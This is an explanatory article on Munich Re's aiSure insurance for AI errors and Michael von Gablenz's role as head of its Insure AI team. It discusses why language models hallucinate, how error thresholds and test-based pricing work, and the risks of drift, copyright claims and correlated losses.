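# Michael von Gablenz on insuring generative AI hallucinations and large language model errors

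## Von Gablenz, Munich Re and the aiSure policy

Michael von Gablenz heads Insure AI, a team at the German company Munich Re that insures businesses against losses from artificial intelligence (AI) errors. The team's product is aiSure, a family of insurance covers that Munich Re first sold in 2018. The first policy covered a predictive model, a type of model that estimates, for example, how likely a payment is to be fraudulent or a machine is to break down. Munich Re has since extended aiSure to generative AI models, which produce new text, images or code. These models are prone to hallucination, which is false or invented output presented as fact.

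Munich Re lists von Gablenz as a contact in Palo Alto, California, in its *Frequently Asked Questions* about AI insurance. He has worked on AI risk since 2018, according to the company's interview with him, *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance*. A colleague, Michael Berger, led the team before him, and most of what the company has published on insuring generative AI is unsigned or by other team members. His views therefore need to be distinguished from the company's, even where they agree.

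### How a wrong answer becomes a loss

An insurer agrees to cover a customer's possible loss in return for a premium, a payment agreed in advance. Across all customers, premiums have to cover expected losses, running costs and a margin for error. If one customer in a hundred loses $100,000 in a year, the expected loss is $1,000 per customer, so an insurer that charges less will lose money on average. A liability is a legal duty to pay, such as the compensation a company may owe when its product harms a customer. Liability insurance pays that compensation on the company's behalf.

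A reinsurer sells insurance to insurance companies. CDO Magazine explains that reinsurers usually deal in rarer and larger losses than insurers do and rely more on statistical analysis. Munich Re sells both insurance and reinsurance. Its aiSure product is odd for reinsurance because the company's product page, *aiSure*, presents AI insurance as suited to frequent, small losses that add up to a large one.

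A large language model is a statistical model of text. Its developers feed it an enormous quantity of writing, hide some of the words, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it gets better at filling the gaps. In the models behind chatbots the hidden word is always the next one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word; the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

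P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where each w is a word and the bar means "given". Truth appears nowhere in the formula. True sentences often come out as likely ones, because the training text contains a great many of them. But where a question is very specific and the training text is thin, a false continuation can be as probable as the true one, and it arrives in the same confident prose. A model that has seen little about one airline's refund rules may produce the rules that airlines typically have.

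Munich Re's unsigned white paper *Insuring Generative AI* gives the example of an American lawyer who used a chatbot to research case law in 2023. The cases in its answers did not exist, but when the lawyer asked whether they were real, it replied that they were. Munich Re writes that further training on labelled examples and human ratings makes such errors less frequent but leaves a residual risk, the chance of error that remains after every technical safeguard.

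In 2022 a customer used a chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. According to the chatbot's answer, he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction afterwards. The airline's rules did not allow this, and it refused to pay. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for the information its chatbot gave customers and ordered it to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a large language model, since the airline gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. Insurers now cite the case as a sign of claims to come, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

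The false sentence caused a loss only because a customer relied on it and a tribunal then held the company liable for it. No airline needs insurance against a single loss of 650 dollars. But where a person who misremembers a rule makes one mistake, a model, as Munich Re points out, repeats the mistake until somebody notices and corrects it. If ten thousand customers had received that answer, acted on it and won the same award, the company would have owed about 6.5 million dollars.

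### The three forms of aiSure

Who bears a loss like this depends on who built the model, who used it and what they promised each other, so Munich Re divides aiSure into three forms.

**Contractual Liabilities** is for vendors, the companies that sell AI models. A buyer often cannot judge from outside how reliable a model is, so the vendor promises to compensate the buyer if the model performs below a stated level. This performance guarantee helps to sell the model, but a young company may be unable to pay what it owes under it. With aiSure, Munich Re pays instead. The white paper's example is a vendor who guarantees that a fraud detection model will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. Munich Re's Frequently Asked Questions use nearly the same example, but the vendor guarantees that the model will catch all of them. With the 99% guarantee, the insurer pays only if the model misses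 more than one fraud in a hundred. A guarantee to catch every fraud would make the insurer pay for the model's ordinary errors too, so the premium would presumably be far higher.

Munich Re also argues that an insured guarantee can replace the long trials that buyers demand before they commit to a model. This sales argument is only partly convincing, because buyers also use trials to find out whether a model suits the work, and a payout only makes up for the money they lose to errors.

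**Own Damages** is for companies that rely on a model in their own operations. The white paper's example is a car manufacturer that uses AI for the final quality check. If the model's error rate rises above an agreed threshold, faulty cars leave the factory and the manufacturer loses money. Munich Re does not require a legal liability before it compensates the customer. The same form covers models that a company has built, bought or adapted.

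**General Liabilities** pays for lawsuits over harm a model causes to other people. In the white paper's example, a university uses an AI model to select applicants and then faces a class action alleging that the model discriminated against applicants.

Munich Re now sells the second and third forms as Financial Losses and AI Liabilities. In the white paper, the liability form covered discrimination claims. The aiSure product page also lists hallucinations, copyright and similar infringements, and regulatory fines among the liabilities.

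An airline in Air Canada's position would probably claim under the liability form for the tribunal's award, and under the financial-loss form for refunds it chose to pay before anyone sued. If it had bought the chatbot from a vendor with a guarantee, it could claim against the vendor, and aiSure would cover the vendor. Coverage would depend on the policy's wording, especially on what counts as a failure of the model.

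### From fraud detection to hallucinations

Munich Re launched aiSure at the end of 2018 and at first found few buyers, Banham (2022) reported in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*. Demand rose as more companies used machine learning, and in 2021 the company formed a dedicated team to expand the business. The first policy was for an anti-fraud model, which suited an insurer well because a payment is either fraudulent or not, the answer eventually becomes known, and the vendor can count how often the model was wrong.

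Munich Re says in the white paper that it insured its first large language model in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, but it doesn't name the model or the task. Much commercial work with language models at that time was sorting documents or extracting facts from them, where errors are about as easy to count as missed frauds. The 2019 policy therefore shows that the team had early experience with the technology, but it is weak evidence that anybody was insuring against invented facts that early.

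In June 2023 the team still presented its work mainly as insurance of model performance. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), a talk to actuaries by the team's underwriting lead for North America, defined AI as a statistical model trained on data "to perform a specific task". ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, does not fit that definition well, because people use the same model to draft contracts, answer customers and write software, and it may be good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

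Munich Re responded with the white paper *Insuring Generative AI*. The paper is undated, but it very likely appeared between 17 August 2023, the date of an article it cites, and 15 February 2024, when The Insurer's *Munich Re warns of “significant” AI exposures within insurer portfolios* (2024) reported a similar warning about AI risks hidden in ordinary insurance policies. Munich Re argued in the paper that a hallucination is a performance failure like any other, in which the model's output differs from what was expected. If so, the company could keep the method it had used since 2018, provided that insurer and customer first agreed on a single task, a definition of hallucination and a way to test for it.

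The white paper makes only cautious claims about how far this had gone in practice. Its chapter on the subject discusses how Munich Re "would" insure generative AI, and concludes that the company "can" cover hallucinations if a customer meets its requirements. Berger was similarly careful in an interview with Computer Weekly. The generative AI risks he mentioned were copyright infringement and discrimination, and he said Munich Re was working with clients to structure insurance for both.

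Munich Re earlier discussed this cover in conditional terms, but it now answers yes to the question of whether it insures generative models, and names hallucinations and copyright infringement as risks it covers. The product page lists hallucinations under two of the three forms of cover, as a source of legal liability and as a cause of bad decisions and lost revenue inside the company that uses the model. Both the answer and the product page are sales material, so they show that the cover is on offer but give little indication of how many companies have bought it. The customers on the product page sell products such as loan decisions, fraud prevention, valuations of luxury goods, malware detection and earthquake warnings, and none of the descriptions mentions a chatbot or any other text generator.

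### Von Gablenz's role and public statements

Munich Re does not seem to have announced when von Gablenz took over from Berger, but press reports place the change in 2025 or the first weeks of 2026. Urosevic, in *Insurers brace for 'silent AI' exposures as underwriting methods evolve*, still called Berger the company's head of AI insurance at a Canadian industry conference in 2025. In February 2026 The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, gave von Gablenz the title of head of Insure AI. In a Data Science Conversations podcast of 28 October 2025, Peter Bärnreuther, a senior underwriter, recalls joining Berger's team, which does not show who was running it by then.

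The team already had an established business when von Gablenz took it over. Mplify's conference biography *Michael Berger* describes the team's work under Berger as structuring insurance for AI risks, including wrong predictions and discrimination. Von Gablenz describes the work similarly, but with more emphasis on research. In the Munich Re interview, he says the company uses its studies with partners such as Oxford and Stanford to set prices, choose which risks to accept, and limit how much it could lose if many models failed together.

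His known public statements are few and recent:

- **22 December 2025, the Financial Times.** The newspaper reported on American mortgage lenders that insure themselves against errors in AI credit screening; the date comes from hapticpaper's *US mortgage lenders insure against artificial intelligence screening errors* (2025). Von Gablenz's remarks, which Insurance Business' *AI makes mistakes?* repeats, were that even the best model will sometimes err or hallucinate, and that Munich Re is "comfortable covering a broad range of error rates", at a premium to match.
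- **25 February 2026, the Mosaic announcement.** The insurer Mosaic began to sell aiSure in partnership with Munich Re. The date follows from a report the next day, Business Insurance's *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage*. Von Gablenz said that the partnership would allow Munich Re to support more companies as they adopt AI.
- **April 2026, the news agency AFP.** In an interview with Urbain, in *Who covers AI business blunders?*, von Gablenz said that no technical measure can fully remove the risk of hallucination, and estimated that the market for AI insurance could outgrow the one for cyber insurance.
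- **Undated, Munich Re Specialty.** In the company's own interview, von Gablenz advises business leaders to treat AI as a problem of risk management more than of technology. He mentions research on how the errors of several models compound, which the company's researchers presented in 2025, so the interview probably dates from 2025 or later.
- **Undated, China Banking and Insurance News.** According to the summary on the page for Munich Re's *Generating content with AI*, von Gablenz called premiums a form of "soft regulation", because a better model is cheaper to insure.

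NBC News has also quoted him. Von Gablenz made no known public statements in 2023 or 2024, when Munich Re worked out its approach to generative AI. His colleague Prosiegel spoke for the team in 2023, and the underwriter Alexandra Matthews did so in December 2024, in a podcast published as PLUS's *Demystifying AI Episode 2 Transcript* (2024). Von Gablenz may well have helped to develop the method in the white paper, but it would be a mistake to credit him personally with it.

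Von Gablenz made essentially the same argument to the Financial Times and AFP. AI systems are statistical models, "any statistical model has uncertainty in it", and so some errors will always remain for an insurer to cover. This is a sound enough case for offering the insurance, but it applies equally to a chatbot that invents one answer in ten and one that invents one in a million. An insurer also needs to know the error rate before it can set a premium.

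## Turning a wrong answer into an insurable event

### Are hallucinations unavoidable?

Insurance Business quotes von Gablenz as saying that hallucination "cannot be technically avoided". His premise is close to a mathematical result, but that result applies to a kind of model that companies rarely deploy for customers.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) showed that a model that predicts text well should produce some false statements even under ideal conditions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result by comparing writing with sorting. Suppose somebody mixes true sentences with an equal share of plausible false ones, then sorts the mixture by accepting every sentence to which the model gives more than a certain probability. The rate at which the model itself writes false sentences has a lower limit:

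false output ≥ 2 × sorting errors − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false sentences. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration and is small when the model's probabilities match how often things occur in the training text. For example, each person's birthday has 364 wrong dates for one right date, so |V| / |E| is tiny, and no pattern in the text helps tell the right date from the wrong ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

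The proof covers base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to answer people. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". A program that looked up a fixed set of answers in a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Developers can likewise train a language model to withhold an answer that is likely to be wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary from the company where three of the four authors worked, separates two claims that von Gablenz treats as one. Accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer a model could find, but a model can avoid hallucinating on them by declining to answer.

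Most tests discourage models from saying "I don't know". They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above t. When t is 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a version of this on four leading models with 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but under penalties of three and nine points all four scored below the zero they would have got by abstaining on every question.

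Abstention can improve a great deal from one generation of models to the next. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) measured how often models gave a wrong answer instead of refusing when they failed to answer a hard question correctly. GPT-4.1 did so 98–99% of the time, and the small GPT-5 models 3–4%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall updated in October 2026, uses nearly the same measure. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on it, 4%, followed by two models at 11% and 14%. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro on the first version of the test.

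A 4% hallucination rate on this test is a share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not of all questions. A model with that rate that answers 60 questions in 100 correctly gives false answers to 4% of the other 40, or between one and two questions in 100. Other tasks show less progress. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. The best of its five models invented 3.63% of the packages it mentioned, practically the same as the best model of 2024, at 3.59%.

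Abstaining also costs money. Suppose a false answer from an airline's chatbot costs €5 on average, and passing the question to an employee costs €1. The airline saves money by letting the chatbot answer whenever the chance of error is below 20%. A chatbot that followed this rule would give some false answers even if it estimated its own uncertainty perfectly.

### Why remaining errors are not automatically insurable

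Von Gablenz's premise is too strong, but the case for insurance requires only that some errors remain in products companies use, either because nobody can remove them or because removing them would cost too much.

But it makes little sense to insure a loss that is certain to happen. If the airline knows that its chatbot's errors will cost about €100,000 every year, an insurer that covers all of them must charge more than €100,000, so the airline would do better to pay for the errors itself. Insurance is useful when the cost might be much higher than expected.

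A loss has to be accidental to be insurable, a requirement lawyers call fortuity. The American Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance* argues that poor model performance can meet it. The insurer and customer agree on benchmarks, the insurer estimates what missing them would cost, and a miss is often due to a change in the data that nobody anticipated. Prosiegel similarly described the cover to actuaries as insurance against "errors above expectation". He compared a model to a portfolio of policies. Each prediction, like each policy, carries a small chance of loss, and the insurer's risk is that total losses exceed the forecast.

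### The procedure in the white paper

Munich Re's white paper on generative AI describes how to find such an excess in a model that writes text. The running example here, an airline's refund chatbot, does not come from Munich Re.

The insurer evaluates the model on **a single specified task**, such as answering questions about refunds, because performance varies from task to task. The white paper gives the example of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It scored in the 99th percentile on the verbal part of an American graduate admissions test but considerably lower on the quantitative part, and it could not solve complex problems in programming contests. Later models have long surpassed those results, but performance still depends on the task. In Artificial Analysis's test, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy but is not among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates.

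The developer restricts the topics and format of the questions the chatbot can answer. If the chatbot also answers questions about visas, a test on refund questions is a poor measure of its total error rate, so the developer has to block visa questions or exclude them from the insurance cover.

Munich Re requires a very clear definition of a hallucination but doesn't supply one. The airline and the insurer might agree that an answer is false if it contradicts the published refund rules. They would still have to decide whether to count a true but misleading answer, and whether an answer with three false claims is one error or three. Such choices can reverse how models rank. Of the five models in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest error rate per package mentioned, at 5.02%, and the lowest per response, at 2.15%. The rankings differ mainly because it refused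 almost a third of the prompts, and each refusal counted as a response without an error.

The test should cover every kind of question the chatbot will receive, or at least a representative sample of them. Munich Re acknowledges that this may be difficult in medicine, law and insurance, where data are often confidential, and suggests continuous testing with human feedback in such cases.

The parties agree on a threshold, the error rate above which the model counts as having failed. Munich Re's Michael Berger told Emerj, a research firm, that end users should know about the threshold and the compensation due if the model exceeds it.

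Testing continues after the policy begins, partly because the chatbot may run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company maintains and can change.

The insurer covers the damage only if the model misses the threshold and the customer suffers a loss. If the airline's chatbot stayed within its agreed error rate but one false answer led to an expensive lawsuit, the airline would receive nothing under this procedure. Other aiSure policies may be more generous, since Munich Re says in its FAQ that it offers different payout triggers and low thresholds.

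The white paper treats hallucination as an ordinary performance failure, as Berger does in Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re’s Michael Berger* (2024), and this view fits the last two steps well. But the definition and the test are much harder than they are for a fraud detector. A question about refunds has many acceptable answers that differ in wording and length, and a false answer may go unnoticed until a customer relies on it.

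The white paper suggests that the expected output could be a point in the model's latent space, which represents the meaning of texts as lists of numbers, instead of a single correct sentence. A tester could then check whether an answer lies close enough to that point. This allows for differences in wording, but it may be a weak test of truth. "You can claim before you travel" and "you can claim after you travel" are very similar sentences, and the Air Canada dispute was entirely about the difference between them.

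The alternative is to have people or other language models grade the answers, but graders also make mistakes. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 answers are false, and that a grader misses one in ten false answers and wrongly rejects one in a hundred true ones. The grader would flag 180 false answers and 98 true ones, giving a measured error rate of 2.8% when the real rate is 2%. If the policy's threshold were 2.5%, the insurer would have to pay even though the real rate was below it. The Edinburgh Futures Institute at the University of Edinburgh recommends statistical checks for bias and consistency wherever language models act as judges. A policy also needs to name the grader, because changing the grader can affect the measured rate as much as changing the model.

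### Pricing from tests

Insurers usually set premiums from records of past claims, but few such records exist for hallucinations. In NBC News' *Insurance companies are trying to avoid big payouts by making AI safer*, von Gablenz said that Munich Re relies more on model tests than on historical losses. He also said that aiSure now primarily covers hallucinations, a stronger claim than the company's published customer list suggests.

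Munich Re's Frequently Asked Questions describe the assessment in two stages. The team first examines how the customer built and maintains the model, looking for weaknesses such as unrepresentative training data. It then uses the model's record to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. According to Prosiegel's talk, the team checks that record for stress test results and for how much performance varies over time and between subsets of the data. Munich Re says it has also developed methods to price this risk automatically, in real time.

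A test can estimate how often a model is wrong, but not how much an error costs. For the airline, that figure has to come from the size of its refunds and court awards, so the price of insurance still depends partly on past losses. Insurance for a fraud detector is easier to price in this respect too, because the amount of each missed fraud is known.

Von Gablenz says the premium will reflect a high error rate, but how much that rate adds depends on the threshold. With a fixed threshold of 3%, a chatbot that is wrong 2.9% of the time is far more expensive to insure than one that is wrong 1% of the time. But if the insurer sets each threshold one percentage point above the tested rate, a chatbot with a steady error rate of 10% could be cheaper to insure than one whose rate averages 2% but fluctuates. This fits Munich Re's statement that both a model's quality and the stability of its performance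 determine the premium.

### Conformal prediction

In his interview with Munich Re, von Gablenz says that the company uses conformal prediction to put a statistical limit on a model's probability of failure. In *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (2023), Singh, Sarna and colleagues from Munich Re and the University of Oxford, including Berger, worked out the method for models that predict a number, such as the health of a battery.

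The method starts with past cases that the model was not trained on. For each case, the insurer records the distance between the prediction and the true value. Suppose the insurer sorts 99 of these errors from smallest to largest. If the next case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th error on the list, so a range extending that far on either side of the next prediction has at least the same chance of containing the true value.

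An insurer needs the reverse calculation, which starts with the largest error the customer can tolerate, say five percentage points of battery health, and estimates how often the model will exceed it. If three of the 99 past errors were larger than that, the method gives a failure probability of 4%, slightly higher than the simple proportion of three in 99. Singh and colleagues prove that their basic version of the method does not, on average, understate the true probability, and an insurer would rather overstate it than understate it. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Singh, 2023), a presentation of a joint project with Munich Re's Insure AI team, applied the same approach to estimating losses and setting prices.

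Von Gablenz calls the method "model- and data-distribution agnostic", which means that the insurer need not know how the model works or assume that its errors follow a particular statistical distribution. But the basic version still assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable, so that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Singh and colleagues also use a weighted version that allows the mix of inputs to change, provided that the past data include every kind of input that will occur and that the relation between inputs and correct outputs stays the same.

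Suppose that 90% of the airline chatbot's test questions are routine and it gets 1% of them wrong, while the other 10% concern bereavement fares and it gets 11% of those wrong. The overall error rate is 2%. If bereavement questions rise to 30% of the total, the overall rate doubles to 4%, even though the chatbot has not changed. An insurer that knows the new mix can recalculate the rate from the old test results. But if the airline rewrites its refund rules, answers that used to be right become wrong, and the insurer can no longer rely on those results.

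The guarantee also applies to the average case, so a bereaved customer of this airline faces a much higher risk than the overall 2%. In the interview, von Gablenz links the method to predictive models and to models that sort cases into categories, without mentioning language models. For a language model, the difficult work is grading the answers. Once a grader has marked each of a chatbot's answers true or false, a simple count gives an error rate, and conformal prediction would probably add little.

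### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from a Munich Re policy. An airline tests its refund chatbot on 10,000 questions, and 200 of the answers are false. The measured error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 2.3% from sampling error. The airline and its insurer set the error-rate threshold at 3%. The chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers a year, and each false answer costs the airline €5.

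At the tested rate, the chatbot gives 20,000 false answers a year. They cost €100,000, and the airline bears this itself. If the real rate turns out to be 4%, there are 40,000 false answers, of which 10,000 are above the threshold. When the policy covers only the excess, the payout is:

€5 × 1,000,000 × (4% − 3%) = €50,000

The airline's total loss is €200,000, so it still bears €150,000. A policy could instead cover all losses once the model misses the threshold, or pay a fixed sum, which is €100,000 in this example.

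| Real error rate | Airline's loss | Payout for the excess only | Payout for all losses | Fixed payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | €100,000 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| 3.1% | €155,000 | €5,000 | €155,000 | €100,000 |
| 4% | €200,000 | €50,000 | €200,000 | €100,000 |
| 8% | €400,000 | €250,000 | €400,000 | €100,000 |

To set a premium, the insurer has to judge how likely each outcome is. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance that the rate stays below the threshold, an 8% chance that it rises to 4%, and a 2% chance that it rises to 8%. Before the insurer adds its costs and a margin, the expected payout is €9,000 if the policy covers only the excess, €24,000 if it covers all losses, and €10,000 if it pays the fixed sum. More than half of the €9,000 comes from the outcome with a 2% chance.

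The test provides almost none of these probabilities. Its upper limit of 2.3% is well below the threshold, so the insurer would almost never pay if the future resembled the test. Nearly the whole premium is for the possibility that the future will differ, for which the insurer has to rely on judgement.

The interval may also be too narrow, since it assumes that the 10,000 answers are independent. If the airline had asked 500 different questions 20 times each, and the chatbot always gave the same answer to the same question, the 200 false answers would be ten mistakes repeated 20 times each. The interval would then run from about 1.1% to 3.6%, and the chatbot might already be over the threshold when the policy began.

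The choice of payout also affects how much money depends on the measured error rate. When the insurer pays only for the excess, a small error in measurement changes the payout by a small amount. When it pays for all losses, a rise in the measured rate from 2.9% to 3.1% raises the payout from zero to €155,000, so both sides have a strong reason to dispute the grading. A fixed sum also jumps at the threshold. The parties don't have to prove the size of the loss, but at an error rate of 8% the fixed sum would leave the airline €300,000 short.

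## Which generative AI risks are insurable

This procedure works only for failures that an insurer and its customer can define and count. In the same white paper, Munich Re sorts generative AI risks largely by how well they meet that condition.

### How Munich Re sorts the risks

Munich Re considers both hallucinations and harmful content, such as hate speech or instructions for building a bomb, insurable once the parties have agreed on a definition and a test. But users often obtain harmful content on purpose by getting around a model's filters, so a test on ordinary questions would understate the risk. Elsewhere in the paper, Munich Re writes more hesitantly that insurance against harmful content "might become a viable part of the solution".

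Bias is insurable if the parties agree on a measure of fairness, but some measures conflict with each other. Suppose 60 of 100 job applicants from one group are qualified, and 30 of 100 from another. A model that picks exactly the qualified applicants is fair by a measure that compares error rates, because it makes no errors in either group. But it picks applicants from the first group twice as often, so it is unfair by a measure that compares selection rates. Only a model that ignored qualifications could satisfy both measures.

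A court may also use a different measure from the one in the policy. Munich Re acknowledges that a discrimination lawsuit can succeed even if the model does well on the agreed measure. The customer would therefore need a liability policy that covers the lawsuit itself, not just a missed threshold.

Munich Re will insure copyright and privacy violations only under definitions narrower than the legal ones. For privacy, it can simulate many attacks that try to extract personal data from the model and use their success rate to estimate how often leaks will occur. For copyright, it can measure how often the model's output is too similar to protected works. Some training methods also place mathematical limits on these probabilities. Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise so that no single person's data has much effect on the model.

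Judges don't use a similarity score to decide whether output infringes copyright. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that American courts look for "substantial similarity", but that the test varies between federal appeal circuits. The Ninth Circuit combines an objective comparison with a subjective one. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that a model's memorisation of its training data is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. A policy based on similarity would therefore cover some output that no court would find infringing and exclude some that a court would.

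Mistakes about the law could be expensive. Munich Re puts statutory damages for wilful infringement at up to $150,000 per instance, so ten infringing images in an advertising campaign could cost $1.5 million before legal fees. The company says it aims to offer full liability insurance as court decisions make the law clearer.

Munich Re does not insure environmental harm, such as the carbon emissions from training a model, because the effects are still under study. A more basic objection to insuring this harm is that much of it is not accidental, since a developer knows in advance that training will use a lot of electricity.

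### Does aiSure already cover copyright?

Munich Re has made conflicting public statements about whether it already insures copyright risks. According to NBC News, von Gablenz said that aiSure mainly covers hallucinations and that the company is exploring cover for copyright. But Munich Re's Frequently Asked Questions describe an existing "IP Liability policy" for providers and users of generative AI. It covers lawsuits over output that is "substantially similar" to a protected work, including legal costs.

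The sources' dates don't settle whether copyright cover is available. In December 2023, Berger told S&P Global (2023), as he told Computer Weekly, that it was still in development. Almost two years later, the underwriter Peter Bärnreuther still spoke conditionally in an interview with Deighan and Diesinger, *Insuring Non-Determinism* (2025). He said Munich Re "would test the model" to estimate the probability of infringement, and would pay the loss and the lawyers' fees if the model infringed. Asked about growth areas in generative AI, he said he was hoping for copyright and legal AI.

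The FAQ is undated, but it names von Gablenz as head of Insure AI, so the current version probably dates from 2025 or later, as does the NBC interview. Munich Re has also updated the aiSure product page, which lists copyright among the liabilities, since the Mosaic partnership of February 2026. Munich Re may therefore have launched the policy after von Gablenz spoke to NBC. It seems more likely that the company was already willing to write such a policy but had sold few or none, since none of the customers on the product page is buying copyright cover.

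The policy, if it is on sale, is described as covering only what a model produces. The FAQ treats lawsuits over training on protected works as a separate risk and does not say that the policy covers them.

### Can prompts reduce copying?

In his interview with Munich Re, von Gablenz cites research showing that changes to a prompt can make generated images less similar to the training data. The study, *Safer Prompts* (2025), is by Reißinger, Li and colleagues from LMU Munich and Munich Re. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 to produce one image from each of 5,000 captions in its training data. A second program scored how similar each image was to images in the training data. The researchers treated a score above 0.85 as a high risk of infringement, and 67 images scored above that.

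They then generated 75 images for each of these 67 captions with each of four types of prompt, or 5,025 images per type.

| Prompt | Images scoring above 0.85 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 2,082 | 41.4% |
| Caption with a list of things to leave out | 1,751 | 34.8% |
| Detailed instructions to be original | 1,026 | 20.4% |
| Four numbered steps, ending with a check | 484 | 9.6% |

The four-step prompt reduced close matches by about three quarters, but its images scored lower for aesthetic quality. Reißinger and colleagues call this "chain-of-thought" prompting, after a technique that gets language models to reason in steps. Stable Diffusion 2 can't reason or check its own work, so the improvement probably comes from the extra words.

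These rates apply only to captions that had already produced a close match, which were 1.3% of the original sample. The comparison also covered only about 12 million of the model's 2.3 billion training images, so it may have missed some copies. One of the paper's examples is a Van Gogh café scene whose copyright expired long ago, so a close copy would count as high risk without infringing it. The study is good evidence that an insurer could reduce copying by requiring certain prompts, but it doesn't show how many lawsuits this would prevent.

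### Drift and the pandemic loss

Fraud is much easier to define than copyright infringement, but Munich Re has lost money on a fraud model because of drift, a change that makes past test results a poor guide to future errors. Bärnreuther told Deighan and Diesinger about a company whose model had learned that short-term hotel bookings were a good sign of credit card fraud. During the pandemic, many honest customers began to make such bookings. The model produced more false alarms and missed more frauds. The company could not retrain it fast enough, and Munich Re had "several small losses".

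Suppose 100 of every 1,000 short-term bookings were fraudulent before the pandemic. If honest bookings rose from 900 to 9,000 and the number of frauds stayed the same, the fraudulent share would fall from 10% to 1.1%. A model that kept rejecting short-term bookings would turn away ten times as many honest customers.

Drift can also cause large losses. Bärnreuther mentions a company that lost over $300 million because its model kept overvaluing houses after prices had fallen. To limit its exposure to drift, Munich Re usually insures a model for one year at a time and assesses how quickly the customer's team can retrain it.

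### When the foundation model changes

A chatbot can also get worse when its foundation model changes, and the airline in the earlier example may not know about the change. For such changes, Munich Re's white paper proposes pausing the cover when performance is expected to fall or has fallen significantly, moving the threshold, or changing the fee.

Pausing the cover, raising the threshold and raising the fee all protect the insurer better than the customer. In the worked example, the airline would receive €50,000 for the errors above its 3% threshold if the error rate rose to 4% for a year. Munich Re would pay nothing if it paused the cover for that year or raised the threshold to 5%. If it left the threshold at 3% and raised the fee, it would have to charge about €50,000 to break even, so the airline would in effect pay for its own loss.

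The customer still benefits if the insurer pays for errors made between the update and its discovery. The policy should therefore specify who has to detect a change, how much notice the insurer must give, and whether a pause affects losses that have already occurred. Vendors need to be especially careful, because they have to pay customers themselves if the insurer can pause its cover but they can't pause their guarantee.

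Without such remedies, the price would have to include the risk of every possible update. Some customers might prefer to pay it, because they mainly want insurance against unexpected changes. But a single update can affect many customers at once, which gives an insurer another reason to limit its exposure to updates.

### Accumulation risk

Accumulation risk is the danger that one cause will produce losses under many policies. Suppose an insurer sells 20 policies, each with a 5% chance per year of a €50,000 loss. The expected total is:

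20 × 5% × €50,000 = €50,000

If the failures are independent, the insurer has a 36% chance of paying nothing and less than a 0.3% chance of paying €250,000 or more. But if all 20 customers use the same foundation model and the only risk is a bad update, the failures all happen together. The expected total payout is still €50,000, but the insurer has a 95% chance of paying nothing and a 5% chance of paying €1 million.

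Most real cases are somewhere in between. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically is from its expected value, is:

L × √(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

Here L is the loss per policy, n is the number of policies, p is the chance of a loss on each, and ρ is the correlation between the losses on any two policies. A correlation of 0 means the losses have no linear relation, as when failures are independent, and 1 means they always occur together. The table shows the standard deviation as a percentage of the expected total loss.

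| Correlation | 20 policies | 2,000 policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 166% | 138% |
| 1 | 436% | 436% |

Selling more policies makes total losses much more predictable if failures are independent, but even a correlation of 0.1 between failures removes most of this benefit. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says in the Tom's Hardware article *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure at a model provider that causes a thousand losses at once.

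Bärnreuther says Munich Re limits the total amount it insures for some types of model, such as fraud detectors, and tries to cover a mix of foundation models in its copyright policies. If the insurer in the example spread its 20 policies evenly over four foundation models that fail independently, it would have an 18.5% chance of losing at least €250,000 in a year, but its chance of losing €1 million would fall from 5% to about one in 160,000.

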